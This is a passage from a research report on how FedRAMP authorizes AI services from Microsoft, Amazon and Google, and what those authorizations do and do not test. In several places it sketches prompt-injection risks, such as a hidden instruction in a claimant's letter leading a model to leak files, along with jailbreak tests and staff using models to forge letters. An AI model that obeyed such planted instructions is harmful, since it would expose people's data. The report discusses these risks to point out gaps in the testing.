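So a successor model can be far less accurate, or refuse far fewer requests, and still count as an adaptive change. The argument for calling a change adaptive is weaker when the models differ in robustness, because that difference can put data at risk.

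GPT-5.6 is probably a real example. Kelley reported its release in ChatGPT Enterprise, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that two of the models, Terra and Luna, became available in GovCloud, Amazon's government cloud, on August 24, 2026. Both additions would be adaptive under FedRAMP's example if neither company exposed federal customer data to a new service. The earlier attack involving one of the models would not by itself have changed their classification.

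The main argument for the new rules is that delay can also do harm. An agency waiting for approval keeps using its old model, which may make more mistakes than the new one and be easier to trick. When ChatGPT Enterprise received its Moderate authorization in April, OpenAI (2026) made a similar argument, writing that public servants "should not have to wait" for secure access to advanced AI. OpenAI has a commercial interest in faster approval, but the concern is reasonable.

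There is little evidence on how long agencies waited. FedRAMP (2025) reported that at the start of fiscal year 2025, authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, but those figures are for authorizing whole services, not for adding a model to one. RFC-0007 strongly criticizes the change process but gives no figures on how long requests took.

The government may also have had an option between a veto and no warning. FedRAMP could require ten business days' notice of a new model without letting anyone block it, as it already does with the final plans for transformative changes. If the provider gave it early access, the benefits agency could use those two weeks to run some old claims through the new model. An agency might also be able to get advance notice by contract, since FedRAMP said in RFC-0007 that the new rules would not override agreements in which a provider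 had accepted additional requirements.

### Which AI services went first

FedRAMP came closest to using measurements of the models themselves in January 2024, when it released a draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) for public comment. President Biden had directed FedRAMP to prioritize generative AI in his 2023 executive order on AI. The draft framework proposed moving as many as three services near the front of the authorization queue for each of three uses: chat, writing and debugging code, and generating images.

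A provider applying for a place would report its model's score on a public benchmark, a standard test with a published leaderboard. FedRAMP planned to require a score in the top quartile of each leaderboard. For chat services, its list included WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, HellaSwag, which tests sentence completion, and MMLU, which FedRAMP described as a test of reading comprehension and question answering. A good score was some evidence that a model was capable, but not that it would ignore a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter or refuse to write a fake letter. FedRAMP wrote that the benchmarks were for deciding eligibility and were "not a quality assessment".

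A few months later, in the final version of June 2024, FedRAMP replaced the benchmarks with model cards, documents in which a developer describes a model. The draft had drawn more than 200 comments in under two months, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). FedRAMP conceded that benchmarks would soon be out of date, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP finalizes emerging technology prioritization framework*. Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes ‘fast pass’ approval process for AI tools* reported that some commenters had also doubted that the scores meant much for agencies' own uses.

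Model cards cover more than the benchmarks did. FedRAMP wanted them to describe a model's suitable uses, training data, limitations, biases and risks, according to IoT World Today's *Federal framework prioritizes emerging tech for government use*. An agency could learn useful things from such a card, but the card is the developer's own account. FedRAMP itself used the cards more narrowly, to check that a service really offered generative AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FedRAMP unveils new framework for prioritizing emerging tech* (2024).

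Among the services that qualified, demand decided who went first. The scoring system in FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) comes to this:

demand score = C + 0.5 × min(I, 4) + 0.25 × min(P, 8)

C is the number of federal agencies using the service or willing to sponsor it, I is the number of indirect customers (other authorized cloud services that use it), and P is the number of potential customers. A service needed at least 3 points and one current customer. One current, two indirect and four potential customers would be just enough. If too many services qualified, those with the highest scores went first. The contents of the model card earned no points, so a service whose card listed serious biases could go ahead of one with a much better card but fewer customers.

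One condition let providers use government data for general AI training only if the government opted in. Otherwise, a prioritized service went through the same authorization process as any other but waited less time to begin. FedRAMP had written in the January draft that the process "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality" of a service. Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's former acting director, made the same point about accounting software in FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP* (2025): "FedRAMP is not evaluating if one plus one equals two".

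The framework was short-lived. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the changelog of FedRAMP (2026) dates the removal of the framework's web page to January 28. On August 18, FedRAMP (2025) published new criteria for conversational AI meant for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to:

- offer single sign-on, automated account management, role-based access control and real-time analytics;
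- keep customers' data separate and protected, and keep anything a model learned from a customer's data inside that customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise;
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the Chief Information Officers Council;
- be available through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide purchasing program;
- be able to meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months.

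This list includes neither benchmarks nor model cards. Real-time analytics might help an agency notice an employee producing fake letters in bulk, depending on what the analytics recorded. The other features control who can use the model and where the data goes. A model that got every disability date wrong could have met all five criteria if enough agencies wanted it.

ChatGPT Enterprise became the first service on the list in September 2025. Providers on the list got extra help from FedRAMP and could apply outside the normal submission period, but they still had to meet the security requirements of the 20x pilot. Since 20x has no High level yet, no model could get a High authorization through this fast track.

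## What the providers' records show about Azure OpenAI, Bedrock and Gemini

Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer the models that agencies use at High through AI services they added to cloud platforms that already had High authorizations, rather than through the fast track. They have kept adding models to those services since. An agency has to check the company's own lists to find out whether an authorization covers a particular model. Amazon lists individual models, Microsoft lists only the service, and Google lists services and features but names models in separate guidance.

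### Azure OpenAI

Azure OpenAI is a service that runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft offers it in two clouds, each with a High authorization. Azure Commercial is open to any customer, and Azure Government is a separate environment for government work.

Azure OpenAI was first covered by the commercial cloud's authorization rather than one of its own. On August 1, 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that the Joint Authorization Board (JAB), which then granted provisional authorizations, had approved the service within the "existing" Azure Commercial environment. Microsoft named GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the image generator DALL-E as models agencies could now build into their applications.

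Azure Government followed on August 12, 2024. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024) describes GPT-4o as "included as part of" the authorization. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) dates the same approval to September 2024. Microsoft had updated the August post on September 3 to add two Defense Department approvals, so it may have confused the dates in the later post.

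The formal record is much shorter than the announcements. Microsoft's list of services in scope, last updated in October 2025, includes "Azure OpenAI" under each cloud but doesn't name any OpenAI models. An agency has to check the Azure Government catalog to see which models are available. In April 2026, Microsoft offered GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o3-mini and GPT-4o in Azure Government, from data centers in Arizona and Virginia.

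The version of GPT-5.1 in the catalog dates from November 13, 2025, fifteen months after Azure OpenAI joined the Azure Government authorization, so nobody could have examined it in 2024. GPT-4o had also changed, but under the same name. The version offered in April 2026 dated from November 20, 2024, three months after the announcement that mentioned GPT-4o, and Microsoft had scheduled a May 2024 version for retirement at the end of March. An agency that saw the same name in the announcement and the catalog could easily have assumed it was getting the same model.

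Microsoft's catalog also warns that GPT-5.1 does no reasoning before it answers unless the customer's code turns it on, so customers who switch from an older reasoning model may need to change their code. This matters more for the quality of answers than for security. If the benefits agency moves its claims application from o3-mini to GPT-5.1 without changing the code, the application still runs, the security controls still work, and the Azure OpenAI entry in the scope list stays the same, but the model no longer reasons through a confusing medical file before it gives a date.

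### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock offers models from many developers through one interface, and its FedRAMP level depends on which AWS region the agency uses. AWS has one certification at Class D (High) for GovCloud and another at Class C (Moderate) for its ordinary regions in the eastern and western United States. AWS's scope list of November 11, 2026 includes Bedrock in both. If the benefits agency sends a claimant's file to a model in the Ohio region, it is using a Moderate service, even if GovCloud offers the same model.

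Bedrock's High authorization began in US-West, one of the two GovCloud regions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization* (2024), posted on August 1. The best-known outside models took longer. On May 23, 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced approval for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and several Bedrock features, including Guardrails, a set of content filters. AWS thus appears to seek approval for each model, even within a service that is already authorized.

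AWS publishes the results in a table, *Amazon Bedrock models*. In May 2026, the table listed 41 models from seven developers, with one column for Moderate in the ordinary regions and another for High in GovCloud. Many models were marked in only one column. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had separate rows, whereas Microsoft's scope list does not separate model versions this way.

A model can go on sale in GovCloud before it gets its mark. AWS's GovCloud documentation directs readers to one page for the models available and to another for their certification status. The launches of 2026 show why an agency needs both:

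| Model | Available in GovCloud | Approval at High announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-OSS (two sizes) and four NVIDIA Nemotron models | April 29 | June 25 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | June 3 | June 25 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | Second half of June | Not with the launch |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | August 24 | Not with the launch |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 | August 28 | Not with the launch |

AWS launched GPT-OSS and Nemotron, open-weight models that anyone can download, 57 days before it announced their approval (AWS, *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026; AWS, *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The gap was 22 days for GPT-5.4, which AWS (2026) introduced in US-West. In a newsletter for late June, AWS (2026) named each newly approved model but described Claude Opus 4.8 only as "now available". In August,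 AWS also announced only the availability of GPT-5.6 (AWS, 2026) and Grok 4.6 (AWS, 2026). AWS may have obtained approval for these models since, so an agency should check the current table.

It is unclear whether an unlisted model falls outside the certification. On its scope page, AWS treats generally available features of a listed service as in scope unless it has excluded them, and has them "reviewed and tested at the next opportunity for assessment". If a model counts as a feature, Grok 4.6 was in scope from its launch, with testing to follow. But AWS would then have little need for a separate table of models, so it is safer to assume that a model without a mark is not yet certified. An agency can still use such a model, because AWS lets customers judge whether an unlisted service suits their data, and an agency official can accept the risk in an ATO.

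Of the three companies, AWS gives the most direct answer about what a model's authorization covers, in a footnote to the same scope page. For Bedrock's serverless models, which AWS runs so that customers have no machines to manage, the certification includes secure transmission, the execution environment, access controls, encryption and monitoring. All five protect the exchange between the agency and the model. "Monitoring" could include checking what the model writes, but alongside the other four items it most likely means watching the system for security problems. AWS wrote "includes", so the list may be incomplete, but it doesn't mention accuracy, refusals or resistance to hidden instructions.

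Judging by the footnote, a model's mark in the table seems to mean only that AWS has brought the model into an environment with the required protections, though readers could easily mistake it for a verdict on the model itself. The June approvals fit this reading. The newly approved models run on Mantle, a newer system for serving models on Bedrock, and AWS supported the announcement with facts about Mantle, such as that its operators cannot see customers' data.

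### Gemini

Google serves agencies from the same public cloud as its other customers and has no separate government cloud like GovCloud or Azure Government. Only its US regions are suitable for High, according to Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview*, reviewed in October 2026, gives these authorizations for products with Gemini:

| Product | Package it belongs to | Certified since | Class and type |
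|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | Google Cloud | December 4, 2019 | D (High), Rev5 |
| Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace apps | Google Workspace | October 28, 2021 | D (High), Rev5 |
| Gemini for Government | Its own | January 21, 2026 | B (Low), 20x |

Gemini for Government therefore has two authorizations at very different levels. The Class B authorization from the 20x pilot covers it alone, while the High authorization covers it as one of many products in Google Cloud's package. The 2019 date is for that package and precedes the first Gemini model by about four years. An agency official who saw "certified since December 4, 2019" beside the product's name might think Gemini had been through seven years of assessments.

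Gemini's history at FedRAMP High starts in March 2025. On March 18, Rison and Hin (2025), in *Gemini in Workspace apps and the Gemini app*, announced authorization for the chat assistant and for the Gemini features in Docs, Drive, Gmail, Meet, Sheets and Slides. Two days later, Gupta and Rison (2025), in *Vertex AI Search and Generative AI on Vertex AI achieve FedRAMP High*, announced it for the platform customers use to build applications with Gemini. Google has since renamed that platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, so "Vertex AI" now appears in the current list mainly as a former name.

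Google's scope list shows authorized services at the top level and the parts of them that are excluded. These exclusions change quickly. In July 2026, Google Cloud excluded NotebookLM Enterprise, a tool for asking questions about a set of documents. By late September, Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* listed the tool, under the name Gemini Notebook Enterprise, as authorized at High except for functions such as audio and video overviews.

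The same guidance lists 21 built-in models in a table, with columns for High and several other government standards. Eight are Google's, including Gemini 4 Argon, and the other thirteen are versions of Anthropic's Claude. Agencies can let staff choose among models or limit them to an approved set. That limit would be a good safeguard for the benefits agency, which could keep examiners on a model it had tested on old claims.

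Google also offers more than 200 models through its Model Garden, some of which customers deploy themselves. For those, Google maintains the authorization of its serving infrastructure and containers but doesn't check whether the deployment complies with the rules. If the benefits agency installed an open-weight model this way, Google's authorization would cover the machines it ran on, and the agency would be responsible for securing the model.

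#### Features outside the authorization

Google's guidance is unusually frank about what the High authorization leaves out. Agencies have to set up Gemini for Government inside Assured Workloads, a Google tool that holds a customer's projects to the rules of a chosen standard. Assured Workloads doesn't block everything that lacks authorization. Google gives instructions for turning off several features by hand, among them:

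- personalization and memory;
- grounding answers in ordinary Google Search or Google Maps;
- the image generator Imagen and the video generator Veo;
- a gallery of ready-made prompts.

An examiner who used the memory feature with a claimant's medical details could put federal customer data into a part of the product that the authorization doesn't cover. Other features can't be turned off, such as connections to two Google databases, Cloud SQL and Firestore. For these, Google's instruction is "Train your personnel not to use unauthorized features that you can't disable."

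Some authorized features let the model read more and do more. Google lists its Deep Research agent, its no-code agent builder, and its connectors to Gmail, Google Drive, Microsoft 365 and Salesforce as authorized at High. A connector to the agency's mail would let the model find a claimant's latest letter without an examiner uploading it, but would also expose the model to any instructions hidden in the letter. The authorization is a reason to trust that the connector handles credentials and data properly, but an agency would have to test for itself how the model responds to the content it receives.

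### Who controls the misuse safeguards

Refusal training is part of the model, so it is present wherever the model runs. The other safeguards depend on the provider and the agency's settings, and government customers sometimes have fewer of them than commercial customers.

Microsoft integrates OpenAI's models with its own content filters, now called Guardrails, and with models that detect abuse. In Azure Government, Microsoft leaves the filters on by default, and an agency that wants different ones has to apply. One good reason to apply is that a disability file may describe self-harm or violence in detail, and a filter that blocks such text could keep an examiner from getting a summary.

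The government cloud differs most in abuse monitoring. Microsoft enables only some abuse monitoring features for Azure OpenAI in Azure Government, and does not specify in its deployment guide which ones are missing. It makes the agency responsible for "reasonable technical and operational measures" to detect and limit use that violates the Product Terms, Microsoft's contract terms. A content filter may not flag an employee's request for a fake agency letter, since a good fake contains no violence or hate. Hundreds of such requests would be more suspicious, but in Azure Government the agency may have to look for that pattern itself.

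Microsoft doesn't explain the difference, but confidentiality is a likely reason. To detect abuse, people or software must examine what users write, and agencies don't want outsiders reading claimants' medical files. In 2023, when agencies had to reach Azure OpenAI from Azure Government through the commercial cloud, Microsoft's recommended steps included requesting changes to content filtering and data logging. Logging helps catch misuse, but it also leaves a copy of sensitive text with the provider.

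Amazon leaves more to the customer. Bedrock's Guardrails, a separate product from Microsoft's filters of the same name, can filter content, remove personal information and keep a model off chosen topics. AWS's *Accelerating government innovation*, a post about the 2025 approvals, describes Guardrails as a way for teams to apply their agency's own policies on responsible AI. An agency could therefore set loose rules. If it used no Guardrails, it would have to rely on the model's refusals and whatever checks AWS runs itself.

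Bedrock in GovCloud also has what AWS calls Zero Operator Access, which means nobody at AWS or at the model's developer can see prompts, replies or model weights during inference. This strongly protects the claimant's file, but it also means no one at Anthropic or OpenAI could notice the fake letters by reading the requests as they came in. Software could still scan the text without showing it to a person.

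The main filter in Google's records is Model Armor, a service that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Google lists it as authorized at High. An agency controls it through templates, which the agency attaches to its applications and can remove. The deployment guidance includes no settings for Gemini's built-in safety filters.

The Defense Department has its own scale for cloud services, on which Impact Level 4 (IL4) is for sensitive but unclassified information. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which grants approvals on that scale, had not finished reviewing Model Armor by September 2026, so Google tells customers at IL4 to remove its templates and disable the service. A Defense Department office that complies runs the same models with one safeguard fewer. The rule is defensible on security grounds, because a filter sees every prompt and a badly secured one could leak them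 all, but it would make little sense if the review were meant to check that models had good filters.

#### How usage policies apply

A usage policy is a contract term that applies to an agency through its agreement with the provider. Azure Government customers are bound by Microsoft's Product Terms and must largely police themselves. On Bedrock, a developer such as Anthropic cannot read prompts during inference, so it would have to learn of a violation from AWS or the agency.

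The FedRAMP scope lists do not include the developers' policies. If a developer relaxed its policy for one agency or tightened it for all of them, the model's entry in AWS's table would stay the same.

#### Does the authorization cover the filters?

The authorization covers several of the filters as software. AWS announced approval for Guardrails as a Bedrock feature, Google lists Model Armor as a service, and Microsoft's list for Azure Government includes Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service separate from Azure OpenAI. The High baseline therefore applies to who can change a filter's settings, how it encrypts the text it scans, and whether the provider patches it.

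Nothing in the three companies' public records suggests that FedRAMP High authorization covers how well the filters work. The lists and announcements include no minimum share of harmful requests that a filter must stop and no limit on the harmless ones it may block. Customers can also loosen the filters and keep using the same authorized service, which would be strange if the authorization depended on how much the filters caught.

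The records leave one possible exception, a filter that a provider's package names as part of how it meets a control. The assessor would have to check that such a filter was in place and working, perhaps with a few test prompts, but only against the provider's own description. The public has no way to know whether any of the three companies' packages names a filter in this way.

### How the announcements compare with the records

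Most of the announcements are accurate if the reader knows what FedRAMP assesses, but other readers could take many of them as praise for the model.

Public descriptions of the approvals differ in wording. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) describes Claude as "approved for use in" High workloads through Bedrock in GovCloud, and FedScoop reported that Amazon had received authorizations allowing Claude and Llama to be used in sensitive government environments. Both tie the approval to a place and a use, as the records do. AWS's post on the 2025 approvals refers to authorizations "for" the models, and its June 2026 notice describes the models themselves as approved. This shorter wording makes it easier to forget that the approval covers the models as hosted on AWS. The same Claude model on another company's servers would have no High authorization unless that company had obtained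 one.

Some providers claim more in their announcements than the authorization can support. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that agencies would get "secure and responsible access to the latest AI technologies". The authorization is good evidence that access is secure, but whether it is responsible depends on filters, monitoring and use, much of which is up to the agency.

Other posts mention FedRAMP alongside claims that have a different basis. Rison and Hin present it as an addition to Gemini's "safety, privacy, and security certifications". These include ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, which they say certifies that Gemini has been "developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". That would be a much broader finding than anything in FedRAMP, and it is a generous description of a standard for management systems. A company can have sound procedures for managing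 AI and still produce a model that gets disability dates wrong. Gupta and Rison go further in their post on Vertex AI. They feature the authorization in the title and later promise that a Vertex AI capability "reduces the risk of hallucinations and ensures fact checking". The capability may reduce the risk, but FedRAMP did not test the claim, and a hurried reader might think it had.

AWS's marketing comes closest to the benefits agency's situation. In a 2026 post, AWS recommends Claude for adjudication and other work "where precision protects the mission", and Grok for tasks "where accuracy is non-negotiable". AWS also promises "Compliance inherited, not rebuilt". Inheritance is a useful part of FedRAMP because an agency that builds on GovCloud can rely on AWS's physical security and encryption instead of documenting its own, but inheritance doesn't cover the precision of the agency's adjudications.

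A model can also launch before it is approved. When AWS launched GPT-5.4 in GovCloud on June 3, it told customers that the model was backed by GovCloud's security and "compliance scope", but the model's own approval came 22 days later. An agency that took the launch notice as confirmation of High authorization would have been wrong until then, though it could have found the correct status on AWS's separate certification page.

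### What the public cannot see

All three companies restrict access to their security packages, which contain the documents that would settle most of the open questions. Federal employees and contractors can request AWS's package from FedRAMP. Commercial customers can get only a partner package, which is guidance on building compliant services on AWS. Microsoft requires proof of a customer or sales relationship, approves people individually, and forbids them to share the documents. Google asks people to email and state their interest.

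Publishing a package would help attackers, because it describes how a provider defends its systems and which weaknesses it has yet to fix. But the package also contains information about the models that would be much less dangerous to release, such as whether the penetration testers tried prompt injection or how the provider classified its last five model updates.

The fullest public statement by an assessor on these services is Coalfire's *Google Services and Workspace FedRAMP Rev 5 Attestation* (2026), a short letter from the firm that assesses Google. Coalfire reports that it analyzed security controls, scanned for vulnerabilities and ran penetration tests between August 2025 and March 2026. It concludes that Google complies with the High baseline and is tracking and fixing all deviations from it. The deviations are in two assessment reports from March 2026 that are not public. The letter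 does not mention Gemini or any other model.

Coalfire (2024) described the same three kinds of testing in almost the same words two years earlier, when Google had not yet announced any authorization for Gemini. Between the two letters, generative AI went from absent to prominent in Google's authorized services. The testers may have added AI-specific attacks that a one-page letter had no room to describe, or they may have tested Gemini like any other web service.

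The letter also isn't evidence about the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 was in Google's table of built-in models by late September 2026, but it came out after Coalfire had finished the assessment. An official at the benefits agency could ask Google for the change notice and the assessment reports to find out what testing, if any, the model had been through, but a claimant who lost two years of payments because of a model's mistake would have only the scope list and the letter.

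## How assessments are done, and what audits and investigations have found

An agency that relies on a High authorization assumes that a firm such as Coalfire tested the service well and that FedRAMP reviewed the results closely. The authorization can therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, even about the infrastructure it covers. In one well-documented case, FedRAMP's reviewers lacked confidence in a service, but FedRAMP authorized it anyway.

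### What happens in an assessment

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) divides the work into verification, which checks whether the provider has put in place the measures it documented, and validation, which checks whether those measures have the intended effect. For example, an assessor could verify the encryption of claimants' stored files by inspecting the storage settings, and validate it by trying to read a file without the key.

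An assessment goes roughly like this:

1. The provider documents how it meets each control and supplies evidence.
2. The assessor reads the documents, questions the provider's engineers, and inspects the settings or code. Documents and screenshots alone are not enough.
3. Where checking everything would add little, a sample will do, such as 50 servers out of 5,000. The provider has to explain any use of sampling.
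4. Software scans the system for known weaknesses. Under the older Rev5 rule, which FedRAMP quoted in a proposal called RFC-0027, scans took place at least monthly, and the assessor ran its own at least once a year.
5. Testers attack the service in a penetration test and a red team exercise.
6. The assessor summarizes what it examined, what failed and what remains in dispute. The provider puts the summary in its package.

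For Class D, each yearly assessment must cover about 100 of the 409 controls, which FedRAMP lists. The others need testing only once every three years, although FedRAMP recommends testing all the controls every year. A control that failed one year must be included in the next year's assessment.

The yearly list includes several controls that could apply to a model, such as input validation and the limit on software privileges. It leaves out the controls on data exfiltration and threat modeling. An assessor could therefore check in 2027 whether anything stops a model from sending claimants' files to an outsider and not check again until 2030, even if the provider replaced the model several times in between.

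Most of the evidence behind today's High authorizations predates these rules and comes from the older, more paper-based process.

### Penetration tests and red team exercises

In guidance from June 2022, FedRAMP (2022) made six "attack vectors", or routes of attack, mandatory in a penetration test:

- **External to corporate:** testers send phishing emails to the provider's system administrators and their managers.
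- **External to target system:** testers attack the service from the public internet.
- **Tenant to management system:** testers use a customer's account to try to reach the systems the provider uses to run the service.
- **Tenant to tenant:** testers use one customer's account to try to break into another's.
- **Mobile application to target system:** testers attack through the service's mobile app, if it has one.
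- **Client-side application or agents to target system:** testers attack through software that the provider installs on customers' machines. ("Agents" here are ordinary programs, not AI agents.)

None of these tests targets an AI model, though two could involve one indirectly. In the tenant-to-tenant test, an attacker could try to make a model reveal another customer's prompts. The management system test includes "abuse of intended function", so an attacker could try to use a model's tools to reach the provider's own machines. Neither test would show whether a model follows a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter when the letter, the model's access and the damage all stay within one agency's account.

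Under the 2022 guidance, assessors could add other attacks that they thought suited the service. The provider had to consider them, and if the two disagreed, an authorizing official could insist on the additions, though this might delay the authorization. Assessors could therefore test for prompt injection, but the guidance did not require it by default.

The guidance also let a company skip attacks that the authorization of an underlying service already covered. If a contractor builds a claims application on Bedrock and seeks a separate authorization for it, its testers don't have to attack Bedrock again. Both services could therefore pass without anyone having attacked the models, if AWS's testers had concentrated on the servers instead.

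A red team exercise is broader and more secret. Schellman, a large assessment firm, describes how it runs one in its *FedRAMP Red Team Assessments FAQ* (2024). Only a few people at the provider know about it. The testers gather public information, get in through phishing or a vulnerable service, and move through the company's network toward the FedRAMP boundary. There they try to extract mock data to see whether anyone notices. If they can't get in, the provider may give them a low-level account to act as a malicious insider.

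This is a good test of whether a provider's staff can detect an intruder, which matters a great deal for the claimants' files. Schellman's description, updated in February 2026, does not mention attacking an AI model or using one to break in.

### Whether newer practice includes the model

The 2022 guidance came out five months before ChatGPT, which helps explain why it doesn't cover language models. FedRAMP's newer rules don't add them either, and they leave the scope of the test to the provider. Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing*, a guide from a consultancy that sells such testing, takes this to mean that the fixed list of attacks no longer applies. Schellman's *A Breakdown of FedRAMP Penetration Test Guidance 3.0* (2022) still presented all six attacks on the list as compulsory in March 2026, a few months before the rules changed.

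FedRAMP explained in its *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) that it was less specific because a minimum tends to become a maximum. If the government requires something every 30 days, providers promise it every 30 days, even when they already do it daily. A fixed list of six attacks could have a similar effect, since testers who finish the list may not try others. A provider of AI services can now plan its whole test around the model or leave the model out.

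Assessors may have less power to object than before, because FedRAMP now tells them not to enforce "ghost rules", demands that appear in no written requirement. An assessor who wanted a prompt injection test would have to tie it to a written requirement. The best argument is probably that providers must look for vulnerabilities, and that leaking files when reading a malicious letter is a vulnerability in the model.

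At the High level, control CA-2(2) calls for specialized assessments. The provider picks at least one kind from a list that includes malicious user testing, data leakage assessment, and performance and load testing. A tester playing a malicious user could reasonably try to jailbreak the model, but a provider could also satisfy the control by only measuring how the service performs under heavy traffic.

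Neither FedRAMP's guidance nor these firms' descriptions of their work gives an agency reason to assume that assessors attack models. Some may well do so, but penetration test reports are not public.

### Microsoft's GCC High

In March 2026, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of Office 365 services, including email and Teams, for sensitive government information. Azure OpenAI runs on a different product, Azure Government, so the case is evidence about how FedRAMP reaches its decisions, not about the security of Azure OpenAI.

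ProPublica drew on internal FedRAMP memos, logs, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. Some sources were anonymous, and former reviewers who lost an argument have an interest in how people remember it, but the documents make the account much harder to dismiss.

The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and the product reached FedRAMP for review that April. Reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where the service encrypts it. They started with Exchange Online and planned to move on to the other services once they had enough detail. According to a former reviewer, Microsoft took months to answer and then sent a paper on its encryption strategy that omitted where encryption and decryption happened. The reviewers never got past Exchange, and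 without the missing details they could not tell whether GCC High protected data at every step, which is one of the most basic things a High authorization covers.

Members of the team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. That is mildly reassuring about Bedrock and Gemini, but it is a general remark about the companies, not a finding about either service.

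By October 2023, FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. Brian Conrad, then its interim director, ended the review and told the company it would have to start over to get an authorization. Microsoft and the Justice Department's chief information officer objected at a meeting that December. In 2024, a new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team, which put the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing two services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems with vulnerability scanning and the speed of repairs, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

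FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024. In its summary, the team wrote that refusing authorization would affect several agencies already using the product, and that authorizing it with conditions was a "better value". In an attached cover report, FedRAMP described the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

The decision had some logic, since refusing would have disrupted agencies that depended on GCC High, and the conditions let FedRAMP keep pressing Microsoft. But agencies could adopt the product while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, so each year of delay made a refusal more disruptive. The same could happen with an AI service if many agencies came to depend on it before FedRAMP finished its review.

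#### How Microsoft and the government replied

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of its authorization. It also said it had never received the second team's criticisms. John Bergin, Microsoft's liaison with FedRAMP, conceded that something was always missing from the diagrams but blamed FedRAMP for not having a standard for drawing them. The reviewers said they had given Microsoft a template.

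In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) called ProPublica's reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer pointed out that authorizations normally include plans for fixing remaining problems. ProPublica had also reported that conditions were not unusual. Lorimer did not address the unusual part, which was granting a conditional authorization when reviewers had examined only two services and lacked confidence in the system as a whole.

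FedRAMP's parent agency, GSA, did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High. It defended the program in general, citing stronger governance since 2020. It said FedRAMP's role is to ensure that agencies have enough information to judge the risk, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote OMB's 2024 memo, thinks the public expects more than that. The memo called for an expert program that could analyze and validate providers' security claims.

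On GSA's view, the GCC High authorization arguably served its purpose, because the package included a warning about the unknown risks. But an official who looked only at the High label would have missed it. Many agencies lack the staff for a thorough review, as ProPublica noted. OMB tells agencies to presume that the assessment in a package is adequate, but that presumption is hard to defend when FedRAMP's own reviewers don't share it.

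### Other failures, and how common they might be

ProPublica also reported that, around the time GCC High reached FedRAMP, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs, found that agencies' own security reviews were sometimes poor. FedRAMP had authorized many of the resulting packages despite missing details. This evidence covers more than a single case, but it predates the models agencies now use, and a former reviewer said FedRAMP became stricter afterwards.

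In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Microsoft had not told the department, whose rules bar foreign persons from its most sensitive data. The company said it monitored the engineers closely, then announced it would stop using them for Defense Department work. It has since ended the practice across its government systems.

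The practice extended to GCC High. The Justice Department normally allows only US citizens to maintain its systems, and one department employee said it learned of the practice from ProPublica. Microsoft acknowledged that the security plan it had given the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020.

An assessor who tests a service against its security plan could easily miss something the plan leaves out. For example, if a model provider's documents described a chat assistant but did not mention that it could send email, an assessor might never test the emails it sends.

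Some providers' staff may also deliberately mislead assessors. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee accused of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and telling colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which said it had itself brought the matter to the government.

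Among other failures, these cases show that a service can receive a High authorization while FedRAMP's reviewers still can't tell how well it protects data. This has happened at least once, even though the program was supposed to make it impossible.

Press investigations don't establish how often services receive authorizations they don't deserve. Reporters investigate the cases that sources bring to them, and sources rarely leak records of successful reviews. One bad authorization among about 660 certified services could mean a failure rate well below one percent, or a much higher rate if most failures stay hidden. To estimate the rate, someone would have to choose packages at random, have a fresh team reassess them, and count how many no longer deserved their authorization. GCC High was also unusually hard to review because Microsoft had built it partly on decades-old software.

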